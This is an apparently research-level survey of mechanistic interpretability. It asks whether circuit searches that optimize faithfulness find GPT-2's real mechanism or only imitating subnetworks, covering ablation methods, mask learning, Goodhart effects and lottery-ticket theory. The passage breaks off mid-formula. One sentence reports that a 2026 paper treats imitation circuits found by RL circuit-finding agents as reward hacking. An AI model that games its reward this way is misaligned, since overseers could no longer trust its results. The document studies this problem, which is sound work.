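# Circuit searches that maximize faithfulness: do they recover the model's mechanism or fit an imitation of the task?

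## Circuits, faithfulness and Goodhart's law

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. They usually study one behaviour at a time, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and look for the small part of the network responsible for it. This part, called a circuit, is a subset of the network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers propose as the explanation of the behaviour. Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so several groups have written programs that search for one automatically. Most of these programs look for a small subset that gives nearly the same output as the full network when everything else is switched off. A circuit's faithfulness is how close its output is to the full network's.

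A circuit search that maximizes faithfulness can find parts of the mechanism, which is the computation that the intact network carries out. It can also find an imitating subnetwork, which gives the same answers when isolated but computes them differently. Both can score very high on faithfulness, and the dispute is over how strongly a high score supports the claim that the search found the mechanism.

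### A transformer as a graph

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one, called the residual stream. The components in each layer add to these vectors. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons, transform the information at each position. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

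Since every component adds its output to the same stream, each component receives the sum of all earlier components' outputs. One can therefore draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Some researchers use neurons or single weights as units instead, and the size of the unit is called the circuit's granularity.

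The most studied example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences. They traced the computation backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name, here John, has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer the last group, the name movers, away from John, so that they copy the remaining name. This is a claim about the model's mechanism, which is much stronger than a claim that these 26 heads matter.

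### Ablating everything else

To test a circuit, researchers run the network with only the circuit working normally. Later components still need some input, so researchers replace the output of everything outside the circuit with another signal. This is called ablation, and there are three common replacements.

Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggested that later components may rely on a signal's average value as a constant offset, which zeroing removes. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar of the sentence but lost the information about which name repeats. Resampling replaces the signal with the same component's value on one other prompt. For the running example, Hanna and colleagues change the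 second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely as the answer.

For a circuit made of edges, Hanna and colleagues write the rule as a sum. The input to a component v is

Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ], summed over all edges from earlier components u to v

where i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, z(u) is the output of u in the current run, and z′(u) is its output on the altered prompt. With every i at 1 this is the ordinary model on the original sentence. With every i at 0 it is the model reading the altered one. The list of ones and zeros is the mask, and mask learning searches for a good mask by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed.

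z(u) comes from the current run, in which ablation has already changed some of the inputs. The components inside the circuit therefore compute on a mixture of real and substituted signals, and don't behave quite as they do in the intact model. The choice of substitute also affects the score, enough that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard the ablation as part of the definition of the task.

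### Two faithfulness scores

One family of scores starts from a measure of how well the model does the task. For the running example the usual choice is the logit difference m, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define normalized faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

where N is the full network, C the circuit, and "empty" the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond what the ablated network already gives, and 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the full model.

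Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and the empty circuit has 0.2. A circuit that reaches 2.6 has a faithfulness of 2.4 / 2.8, or 0.86. A circuit that reaches 3.4 has a faithfulness of 3.2 / 2.8, or 1.14, because it favours Mary more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain.

A circuit that scores above 1 has missed something. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that attend to the right name and lower its logit, the opposite of what the name movers do. A search that maximizes the logit difference is rewarded for leaving these heads out, although the intact model uses them on every such sentence. Mueller and colleagues respond by splitting faithfulness into two measures, each taken across many circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio is the area under f, so higher is better and 1.14 beats 0.86. The circuit-model distance is the area between f and 1,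 so those two circuits tie because both are 0.14 from 1. Mueller and colleagues recommend the distance to anyone who wants to explain the full algorithm.

The other common score compares whole probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a circuit C from the full model N on one prompt is

KL = Σ p_N(t) · log( p_N(t) / p_C(t) ), summed over all possible next tokens t

averaged over the prompts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate, so low means faithful. (Some papers flip the sign to make higher better.) Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 0.6, John 0.1, and some third word the remaining 0.3. A circuit that gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 has a divergence of about 0.04. One that gives 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 has about 0.10. The second circuit is more confident of the right answer than the model is, and KL counts that against it, where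 normalized faithfulness would put it above 1.

KL divergence is therefore the better guard against circuits that outperform the model, but it still only compares outputs. ACDC, the search algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), starts from the output and tries removing each edge, dropping it for good if the KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold.

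### Sufficiency, necessity and mechanism

Both scores measure sufficiency, meaning whether the behaviour survives when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. To test necessity, the experimenter instead ablates the circuit inside an otherwise intact model and checks whether the behaviour goes away. Neither experiment shows whether the circuit, running alone, computes the answer as the intact model does.

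Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a circuit is faithful but incomplete. A model runs two identical circuits in parallel, and either one is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful and neither is necessary, but an explanation that names only one leaves out half of the mechanism. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying.

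A necessity test is also easier to pass than it sounds. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small still performs well when any single MLP is removed, except the one in the first layer. So any subnetwork that includes that MLP will very likely pass, whatever else it contains.

"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed a stricter criterion than faithfulness, called completeness. Removing any subset of the circuit's heads should leave the circuit and the full model with similar performance. The circuit has 26 heads at several token positions, which makes too many subsets to check, so the paper tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search for bad cases found a discrepancy of 3.09, against a full logit difference of 3.56. This well-known hand-made circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. A simpler circuit, built for comparison,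 left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's logit. It was about as faithful, but it also failed the easier tests with random subsets and whole classes of heads.

Faithfulness may also fail to single out one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for a model that contains two circuits for the same task that are both faithful within a set tolerance but overlap little. The model may use both redundantly, or one may be an imitation, and the sufficiency scores are equal in either case.

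### When the score becomes the target

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, two of which apply directly to circuit search.

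In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score on a noisy measure also favors candidates whose scores were raised by noise. Suppose a thousand candidate circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and the finite sample of prompts adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the thousand will measure about 0.96, but will drop back to about 0.80 on fresh prompts. Real searches have far more than a thousand candidates, since GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges have 2^32,491 subsets. A gradient search doesn't examine them one by one, but it has all of them to choose from.

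The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how its error is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and study the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, this correlation weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy has a much heavier tail than the goal, the correlation can turn negative, and increasing the measure further then harms the goal. The theorems are not specific to circuit search, so we would need measurements to find out which kind of discrepancy it has.

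Extremal Goodhart is the more worrying form for circuits. It occurs when strong optimization reaches cases where the score no longer tracks the goal at all. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for, so its readings track storm damage only up to that speed. Researchers came to trust faithfulness as a measure through circuits they had traced head by head, with an account of what each head does. An optimizer can settle on combinations of components that no researcher would have proposed.

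Fresh prompts do not necessarily help with this. Suppose every sentence in the search set mentions the recipient first, as the running example does. Copying the first name then always gives the right answer, so a subnetwork that does only that will score as well as one that detects the repeated name, on both the old sentences and new ones with the same structure. The standard dataset mixes both orders of names, which rules out this shortcut but may leave others open. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement-learning agents to find circuits, treats the danger as a form of reward hacking and checks whether its circuits are necessary and whether they contain the components that human analysts had already found.

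Researchers often use faithfulness both to decide which connections a search keeps and to choose which circuit to present, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared equally sized circuits from four search methods on four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better KL score agreed less often with the full model's answers on held-out prompts. Both measures are of behaviour under ablation, so this disagreement is not direct evidence about mechanisms, but it does mean that selecting by KL score can give the wrong circuit even by a behavioural standard.

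When a search is built to maximize faithfulness, a high score shows at least that the network contains a subnetwork that reproduces the full network's output on these prompts under this ablation. This is useful, since Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model, and an unfaithful circuit is a poor explanation. Mueller and colleagues also found mask optimization among the best methods for locating circuits, though their main rankings are themselves computed from faithfulness. Whether a high score shows anything more depends on how common imitating subnetworks are and whether a search finds them more easily than it finds the mechanism.

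Whether a circuit recovers the model's mechanism matters most to someone who wants to use it to predict what the model will do on untested inputs. Wang and colleagues tried this. Their circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they wrote passages that also repeat the recipient's name, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. A researcher who had only the first-name copier, which ignores repetition, would have had no reason to expect a second "Mary" to matter. Wang and colleagues caution that enough effort would have turned up such examples without the circuit, and that some heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

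## How mask learning searches for a circuit

Each entry in a finished mask is 0 or 1, but gradient descent changes numbers in small steps. Mask learning therefore lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. In the ablation formula above, an edge with i = 0.7 passes on 70% of its real signal and 30% of the substitute. One backward pass then shows, for every edge, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would improve the score.

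Each edge must still be either in or out of the finished circuit. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a search that adjusts the fractions directly can get stuck between 0 and 1. Most methods avoid this by drawing each mask entry at random at every step, from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. The search then learns the distribution instead of the entry.

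### The hard concrete distribution

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, take this distribution from earlier pruning work by Louizos, Welling and Kingma. Each unit, which may be a weight, a neuron or an edge depending on the granularity, has one real-valued parameter θ. At every step the search computes the unit's mask entry z as follows:

u = a random number between 0 and 1

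s = σ( ( log( u / (1 − u) ) + θ ) / β )

z = min( 1, max( 0, 1.2 · s − 0.1 ) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a temperature. Lowering β pushes the values of s closer to 0 and 1, but s never reaches either. The last line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so it can be exactly 0 or 1.

With β = 2/3 and θ = 1, a draw of u = 0.3 gives s = 0.56 and z = 0.57, so the edge carries a mixture of real and substituted signal. A draw of u = 0.9 gives s = 0.99 and a stretched value of 1.09, so z is exactly 1. An edge with θ = 0 is fully off in 17% of draws, fully on in 17%, and partly on in the rest. At θ = 3 it is fully on in 80% of draws and fully off in 1%, and at θ = −3 these two percentages swap.

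All the randomness comes from u, so for any given draw, z is a deterministic function of θ and the gradient of the loss can flow back to θ. When z is exactly 0 or 1, a small change in θ doesn't change z, so the draw gives no gradient for that unit.

### The loss, the sparsity penalty and rounding

The search minimizes a sum of two terms:

total loss = L(masked network) + λ · R(θ)

L measures how badly the masked network performs, either as the error on the correct answers or as the KL divergence from the full model. R is the average probability that a mask entry is not zero. For one unit, this probability is σ(θ + 2.4β), which at β = 2/3 is 0.99 for θ = 3 and 0.20 for θ = −3. L alone would put little pressure on the search to remove units. Adding R lowers every θ unless removing the unit would raise L enough to counteract it.

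λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Cao and colleagues keep it at 0 for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half and then hold it fixed, so the search first identifies which units matter. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) sets a target for the share of edges to remove and raises that target from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. A penalty grows while the share removed is below the target.

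At the end, the search has to round every mask entry to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues use the average mask value as the share of entries to keep, then find the threshold that keeps exactly that share. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding changes the circuit slightly, so the faithfulness that matters is the one measured after rounding.

### How greedy search and gradient scoring differ

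ACDC also uses the KL divergence, but it decides on one edge at a time. Each decision accounts for the edges it has already removed but not the ones it will remove later. It also has to run the network separately for every edge, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for a model with millions of edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in 2023, is much faster. It estimates the effect of ablating an edge by multiplying the difference between the real and substituted signals by the gradient of the score, then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. This is a linear approximation to a network that is far from linear. EAP-IG, a refinement from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the altered and original inputs, so the estimate depends less on the gradient at any one point. Both methods score each edge as though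 all the others were still in place, and measure the faithfulness of the resulting circuit only after the search.

Each step of mask learning runs the network with thousands of edges wholly or partly ablated at once and computes the loss from that run. Researchers later score the circuit with nearly the same experiment. Mask learning can therefore find edges that work well together even when no single edge stands out, which helps when the mechanism depends on interactions. It also optimizes the faithfulness score more directly than the other methods, so it is the most exposed to the Goodhart effects described earlier.

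### Four versions of the method

Cao and colleagues call their method subnetwork probing. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, moves the masks to the edges between components. Uniform gradient sampling, from Li and Janson, replaces the hard concrete distribution with a simpler one. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, which masks weights and edges together.

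| Method | Unit masked | Ablation | Loss, apart from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | Weights, neurons or whole weight matrices | Zero | Error on the correct labels |
| Edge Pruning | Edges, with a second mask for nodes | Signal from an altered prompt | KL divergence from the full model |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Edges | A learned constant, or one of the usual substitutes | KL divergence from the full model |
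| DiscoGP | Single weights and edges | Zero | Improbability of the full model's top answer, plus a completeness term |

Cao and colleagues developed subnetwork probing to test whether BERT, a language model that reads text without generating it, encodes properties such as a word's part of speech, rather than to discover circuits. BERT does not label parts of speech by itself, so they trained a small classifier on its output together with the mask. The resulting subnetworks reached 93.4% accuracy on that task, against 90.3% for the standard approach of training a small neural network on BERT's output. On two of the three tasks, even a mask with only 72 entries, each switching a whole weight matrix on or off, gave high accuracy. These results show that BERT contains what the task needs, but they can't show how BERT does the task, because BERT didn't do it before the search. To check how much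 the search itself can contribute, Cao and colleagues also ran it on networks with reset weights, which a later section covers.

Conmy and colleagues turned this into a circuit-discovery method by dropping the classifier, switching the loss to KL divergence from the full model, and replacing zeros with activations from altered prompts.

Masking edges takes more engineering than masking nodes. Two components in the same layer may read different mixtures of earlier signals, so Edge Pruning keeps all earlier outputs and adds them up separately for each component instead of keeping one running sum. This uses more memory. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so they added a mask for each node and multiplied the two. The search can then drop all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

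In uniform gradient sampling, θ is the estimated probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. With probability θ(1 − θ), the search draws the mask entry uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise it sets the entry to exactly 0 or 1. Fractional values therefore go mostly to uncertain edges. An edge with θ = 0.5 gets one 25% of the time, and an edge with θ = 0.9 only 9% of the time. Using substitute values from altered prompts, this search found a circuit of 385 edges for indirect object identification with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest comparable ACDC circuit needed about twice as many edges. Li and Janson report that their method beat ACDC, EAP and a hard concrete search at every circuit size, on both tasks they tried and under each kind of ablation.

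### What to put in place of a removed signal

Li and Janson's other proposal concerns the ablation. They argue that removing a component can do damage by depriving the rest of the network of information, and may also do damage by sending it a misleading signal. Suppose a classifier uses one component's signal to distinguish two inputs. If that signal is removed without a misleading replacement, the classifier should give each answer a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the signal from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of one and the divergence is infinite.

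Optimal ablation replaces each removed signal with a constant that is the same for every prompt and is trained by gradient descent to minimize the loss. In a circuit search, the constants and the mask are trained together. For the median head or MLP on the indirect object task, optimal ablation does 11% as much damage as zero ablation, so most of the damage from zeroing a component comes from something other than lost information. Circuits of 1,000 edges had 32% lower KL divergence with optimal constants than with signals from altered prompts, and 88% lower than with signals from random prompts.

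Li and Janson also compared hand-traced circuits with optimized ones. On the indirect-object task, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-traced one by only 29% under optimal ablation, while smaller optimized circuits improved on it by 84% to 85% under the other, older ablations. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older ablations penalize good circuits unfairly. The same result would be expected if the optimizer were exploiting those ablations, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

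Optimal ablation carries its own risk because it adds a fitted vector for each component to an already flexible search. Li and Janson concede that it may bring out mechanisms that the model did not use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity.

Yu and colleagues instead defend zero ablation as the strictest test. They measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, between signals from original and altered prompts. For indirect objects it was 0.996, against about 0.6 for a signal from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that the usual substitutes leak most of the original information. But an altered prompt is meant to change only the names, so some of this leakage is intended. Zeroing removes the leak, but it also feeds the circuit signals that the network never receives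 in normal use, and a search under zero ablation can select components for how well they work with such signals.

DiscoGP's circuits do very well by this standard. Its circuit for indirect objects was 100% accurate with 1.8% of GPT-2 small's weights and 2.0% of its edges, while an ACDC circuit with 2.5% of the edges was 51.6% accurate, about chance. The edge-only version of DiscoGP kept every MLP and more heads in the lower layers than the hand-made circuit, but left out many of the middle and upper heads that Wang and colleagues had explained. Yu and colleagues conclude that the hand-made circuit missed essential parts, but the mismatch could equally come from the change of ablation.

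### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small and CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored the circuits on held-out prompts, whereas earlier papers had used the same prompts for search and evaluation. On the two simplest tasks, the three methods' circuits were about equally faithful unless they were very small. Edge Pruning's circuits were clearly more faithful on indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates and on completing a date with a later year.

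The gap between Edge Pruning and the older methods, ACDC and EAP, is easiest to see on the indirect object task with 96.6% of the edges removed, which leaves about 1,100. With 200 search prompts, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25, ACDC's had 0.92 and EAP's had 3.47. Picking one of the two names at random would give 0.69. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC over five hours, and EAP 21 seconds. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning reached 0.20 in 51 minutes, while EAP got no better and ACDC was too slow to run. The improvement also holds on new sentences, so it isn't just noise from a small sample. But those sentences come from the same templates, so a shortcut that works for those templates would also work on them.

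They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges and is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One search used prompts with an instruction, and the other used prompts with three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

| Network | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, solved examples |
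|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit from instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit from solved-example prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The circuits keep less than 0.04% of the model's edges and lose at most 2.75 points of accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find them. They share 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, and each works fairly well on the other kind of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much the same mechanism in both settings. Testing each circuit on the other kind of prompt gives good evidence for this, because those prompts weren't used to find it. However, each circuit loses accuracy in that test, and the instruction circuit falls almost 15 points short of the full model on prompts with solved examples, so it leaves out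 a good deal of what the model does with them.

Accuracy makes the circuits look closer to the model than they are. On instruction prompts, the circuit was just 2.75 points less accurate than the full model, but it gave the same answer only 90% of the time. A circuit that explained the model completely would also make the model's mistakes. If every answer is either True or False, the circuit was right and the model was wrong on about 3.6% of all prompts, which is about a fifth of the model's mistakes.

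### Right answers or the model's answers

A loss based on correct answers counts those 3.6% of prompts as successes, whereas a loss based on the model's output counts them as errors. This is the main reason fitting correct answers encourages imitation. Li and Janson describe a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. Judged by correct answers, the part without the noise is a complete explanation, even though it leaves out the noise the model adds every time.

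They also note that a model may give up some performance on one task to do better on the rest of its training data. The components responsible are part of how the model handles the task, but removing them improves the score when the search optimizes for correct answers. It doesn't when the loss is KL divergence from the full model's output.

When ACDC optimized the logit difference, Conmy and colleagues could not recover the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. ACDC did recover them when it minimized KL divergence, but only at very small thresholds, so the better loss does not guarantee that a search will find them.

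Matching the model's output is also much harder than matching the correct answer. A correct answer specifies one token per prompt, and a great many subnetworks might prefer "Mary" to "John". The model's distribution assigns a probability to each of roughly 50,000 tokens, and far fewer subnetworks will reproduce all those probabilities by accident. The prompts the model gets wrong are the most useful for ruling out imitations. GPT-2 small errs far more often than usual on the passages with an extra sentence about Mary. A subnetwork that always finds the right name there would have a low error on the answers and a high KL divergence from the model.

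Yu and colleagues object to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because it penalizes a circuit for differences in predictions unrelated to its task. This is a fair point, since a circuit for choosing names should not need the parts that set the probability of every other word. DiscoGP's loss uses the model's own top answer as the label, so it preserves the model's mistakes but not its uncertainty, since the loss continues to fall as the circuit becomes more confident than the model. A second term, for completeness, pushes the rest of the network towards guessing when the circuit is removed.

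### An example with three components

A circuit that matches the model's output may still be an imitation. Suppose three components, A, C and D, contribute to the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, and an ablated component contributes 0. On the search prompts, A and C each add 2 and D adds −2. On a new type of prompt, A still adds 2, but C and D add 0. The full model's margin is 2 on both types of prompt, so a circuit's faithfulness is its margin divided by 2.

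| Circuit | Margin, search prompts | Faithfulness | Margin, new prompts | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {C} | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {A, C, D} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A mask search that rewards correct answers, with a light sparsity penalty, selects {A, C}. Dropping D raises the margin from 2 to 4, which raises the probability of the right answer from 0.88 to 0.98 when there are only two possible answers. Minimizing KL divergence from the full network's output avoids this choice, because the divergence is 0.13 for {A, C} and 0 for {A}, {C} and the full network. The sparsity penalty then rules out the full network.

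That leaves {A} and {C}, which are equally small and equally faithful. A and C do exactly the same thing on the search prompts, so their parameters start with the same expected gradient, and the random draws during training decide which one survives. If {C} survives, the circuit is perfect on every held-out prompt of the old type and at chance on the new type. DiscoGP's completeness term does not distinguish {A} from {C} either, because removing {C} leaves A and D, removing {A} leaves C and D, and both pairs add up to 0.

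ACDC has a similar problem, although it doesn't use gradient descent. It would keep all three components with a threshold below 0.13, because removing any one of them changes the output. That circuit is right on both types of prompt, but it is the whole network. With a threshold of 0.2, ACDC can keep {A}, {C} or {A, C}, depending on the order in which it tests the components. Only the new prompts show that A works without the other two, and that C and D have to be kept or removed together.

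Bhaskar and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in GPT-2 small by running Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks, with different random seeds. The circuits were almost identical in size and KL divergence, but their edges differed more. For most pairs, 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both. If the two circuits are the same size, that means they share about two thirds to four fifths of their edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant, and they warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the computations that the full model needs.

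They also ran a check whose results favour mask learning. They removed each circuit edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and compared the damage. In all four circuits tested, every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges mattered slightly to the circuit and not at all to the model, which they attribute to backup components that the circuit lacks. This check is better evidence than faithfulness alone because it includes experiments on the intact model. But the circuit {C} in the three-component example would pass it, since removing C reduces the margin from 2 to 0 in both the full network and the circuit.

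## What theory and exhaustive counts say about masks

How often a mask search returns an imitation depends partly on how many imitations exist. The clearest theoretical results concern networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so a subnetwork that does a task well cannot be the network's mechanism for it.

### Random networks contain almost any smaller network

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network after training, even when trained on its own. Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that a large enough random network also contains a subnetwork that performs well with no training at all, which is known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved it for fully connected ReLU networks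 in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The theorem covers any target network with l layers whose weights are not too large. It compares this target with a second network that has 2l layers, with every weight drawn at random between −1 and 1. If the second network is wide enough, then with high probability some mask on its weights leaves a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's for every input up to a fixed size. ε can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller ε requires more width.

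Since the guarantee covers all those inputs, a held-out test would not distinguish the subnetwork from the target. If the target runs a correct algorithm for some task, the masked random network passes any behavioural test of that algorithm, even though the full random network outputs noise. Requiring a small circuit doesn't help much either, because the number of weights the mask keeps is proportional to the number in the target, however large the random network is.

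### Building one weight out of several

The proof builds the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.25. The random network has an extra layer of neurons between x and the output, and each path through one of these neurons multiplies x by the product of two random weights. A ReLU neuron only lets one sign through, so the construction needs one path for positive x and another for negative x. If the extra layer is wide enough, it probably contains a path for each sign whose product is close to 0.25, and the mask removes the rest. Repeating this for every weight in a layer replaces one target layer with two random ones, which is why the random network is twice as deep.

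Waiting for a single random number to land close enough is expensive, because the number of candidates needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, keep several paths and let them add up. Take five fixed weights: 0.62, −0.41, 0.17, −0.85 and 0.33. The single weights closest to 0.25 are 0.17 and 0.33, which both miss by 0.08. The five weights have 32 subsets, and the best of these is

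0.62 + 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.85 = 0.27

which misses by 0.02. The same five weights also come within 0.06 of any other target between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas a search that could keep at most one of them would sometimes miss by 0.2. A sixth weight would double the number of subsets, so the error shrinks roughly exponentially as weights are added. The computer scientist George Lueker proved in 1998 that a number of random weights proportional to log(1/ε) is enough.

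Pensia and colleagues rebuilt a network with 397,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. For each weight, a solver picked a subset of about 21 random numbers whose sum came within 0.01 of that weight. The rebuilt network had the same accuracy, and the solver took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

The saving in width is enormous. For a target with l layers of n neurons each, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the two papers' bounds on the width of the extra layers are

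Malach and colleagues: n² · (64 · l² · n³ / ε²) · log( 2 · n² · l / δ )

Pensia and colleagues: C · n · log( n² · l / min(ε, δ) )

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the target. With two layers of 100 neurons, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the older bound asks for about 4 × 10¹⁵ neurons and the newer one for about 1,450 times C.

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently reached a similar result. They build each weight from pieces of shrinking size, roughly as a binary number adds up halves, quarters and eighths, and the mask decides which pieces to include. This requires drawing the random weights from a distribution that produces many very small values. The construction drops the limits on the target's weights, but the number of extra neurons per weight then grows in proportion to the target's depth.

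These theorems prove that a good mask exists, but finding it is a separate problem. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best weight mask for every possible dataset. This is a worst-case result, but in practice gradient searches do find good masks in random networks, as the next section describes.

### How much a mask can store

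Pensia and colleagues also used a counting argument to prove that the logarithm is close to unavoidable. Each mask gives one function. To imitate every linear function of a certain size to within ε, a random network needs at least as many masks as there are functions more than ε apart, and therefore enough weights to have that many masks.

The same kind of count applies to circuits. One can check the figure of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small by adding up the connections. Each attention head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key decide which tokens the head attends to, and the value decides what it copies. Counting these inputs separately gives 28,512 edges between heads, the figure that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also uses. The other 3,979 run to or from the MLPs, the token embeddings and the output.

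A mask that keeps 1% of these edges selects 325 out of 32,491. There are about 2^2,620 such masks, so specifying one takes about 2,600 bits, while specifying 100 yes/no answers takes only 100. Even if only one mask in 2^100 gave the right answer on all 100 prompts, about 2^2,500 masks would do so. If the circuit also had to match the model's output more closely, by putting the margin between the two names at the right one of ten levels, each prompt would take 3.3 bits and 100 prompts would take 332, which is still far below 2,600.

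The number of nodes or edges to mask depends heavily on granularity. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains 55,465 mask parameters for GPT-2 small, which has 124.5 million weights. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each token position its own copy of the graph, which results in about 593,000 edges for one version of the indirect object task.

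| Unit switched on or off | Number in GPT-2 small | Number kept | Bits in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 26 | 95 |
| Edges | 32,491 | 1% | 2,600 |
| Nodes, in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* | 55,465 | 1% | 4,500 |
| Edges, separate for each token position | about 593,000 | 1% | 48,000 |
| Single weights | 124.5 million | 1% | 10 million |

The first row uses the size of the hand-made circuit from Wang and colleagues, which has 26 heads. Even if those heads had been chosen only for their score, the choice could not have stored 100 arbitrary answers.

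Learning theory turns bits into a guarantee about new prompts. Suppose a search chooses among M candidate circuits using n independent prompts. With 95% probability, no candidate's accuracy on those prompts exceeds its true accuracy by more than

√( (ln M + ln 20) / (2n) )

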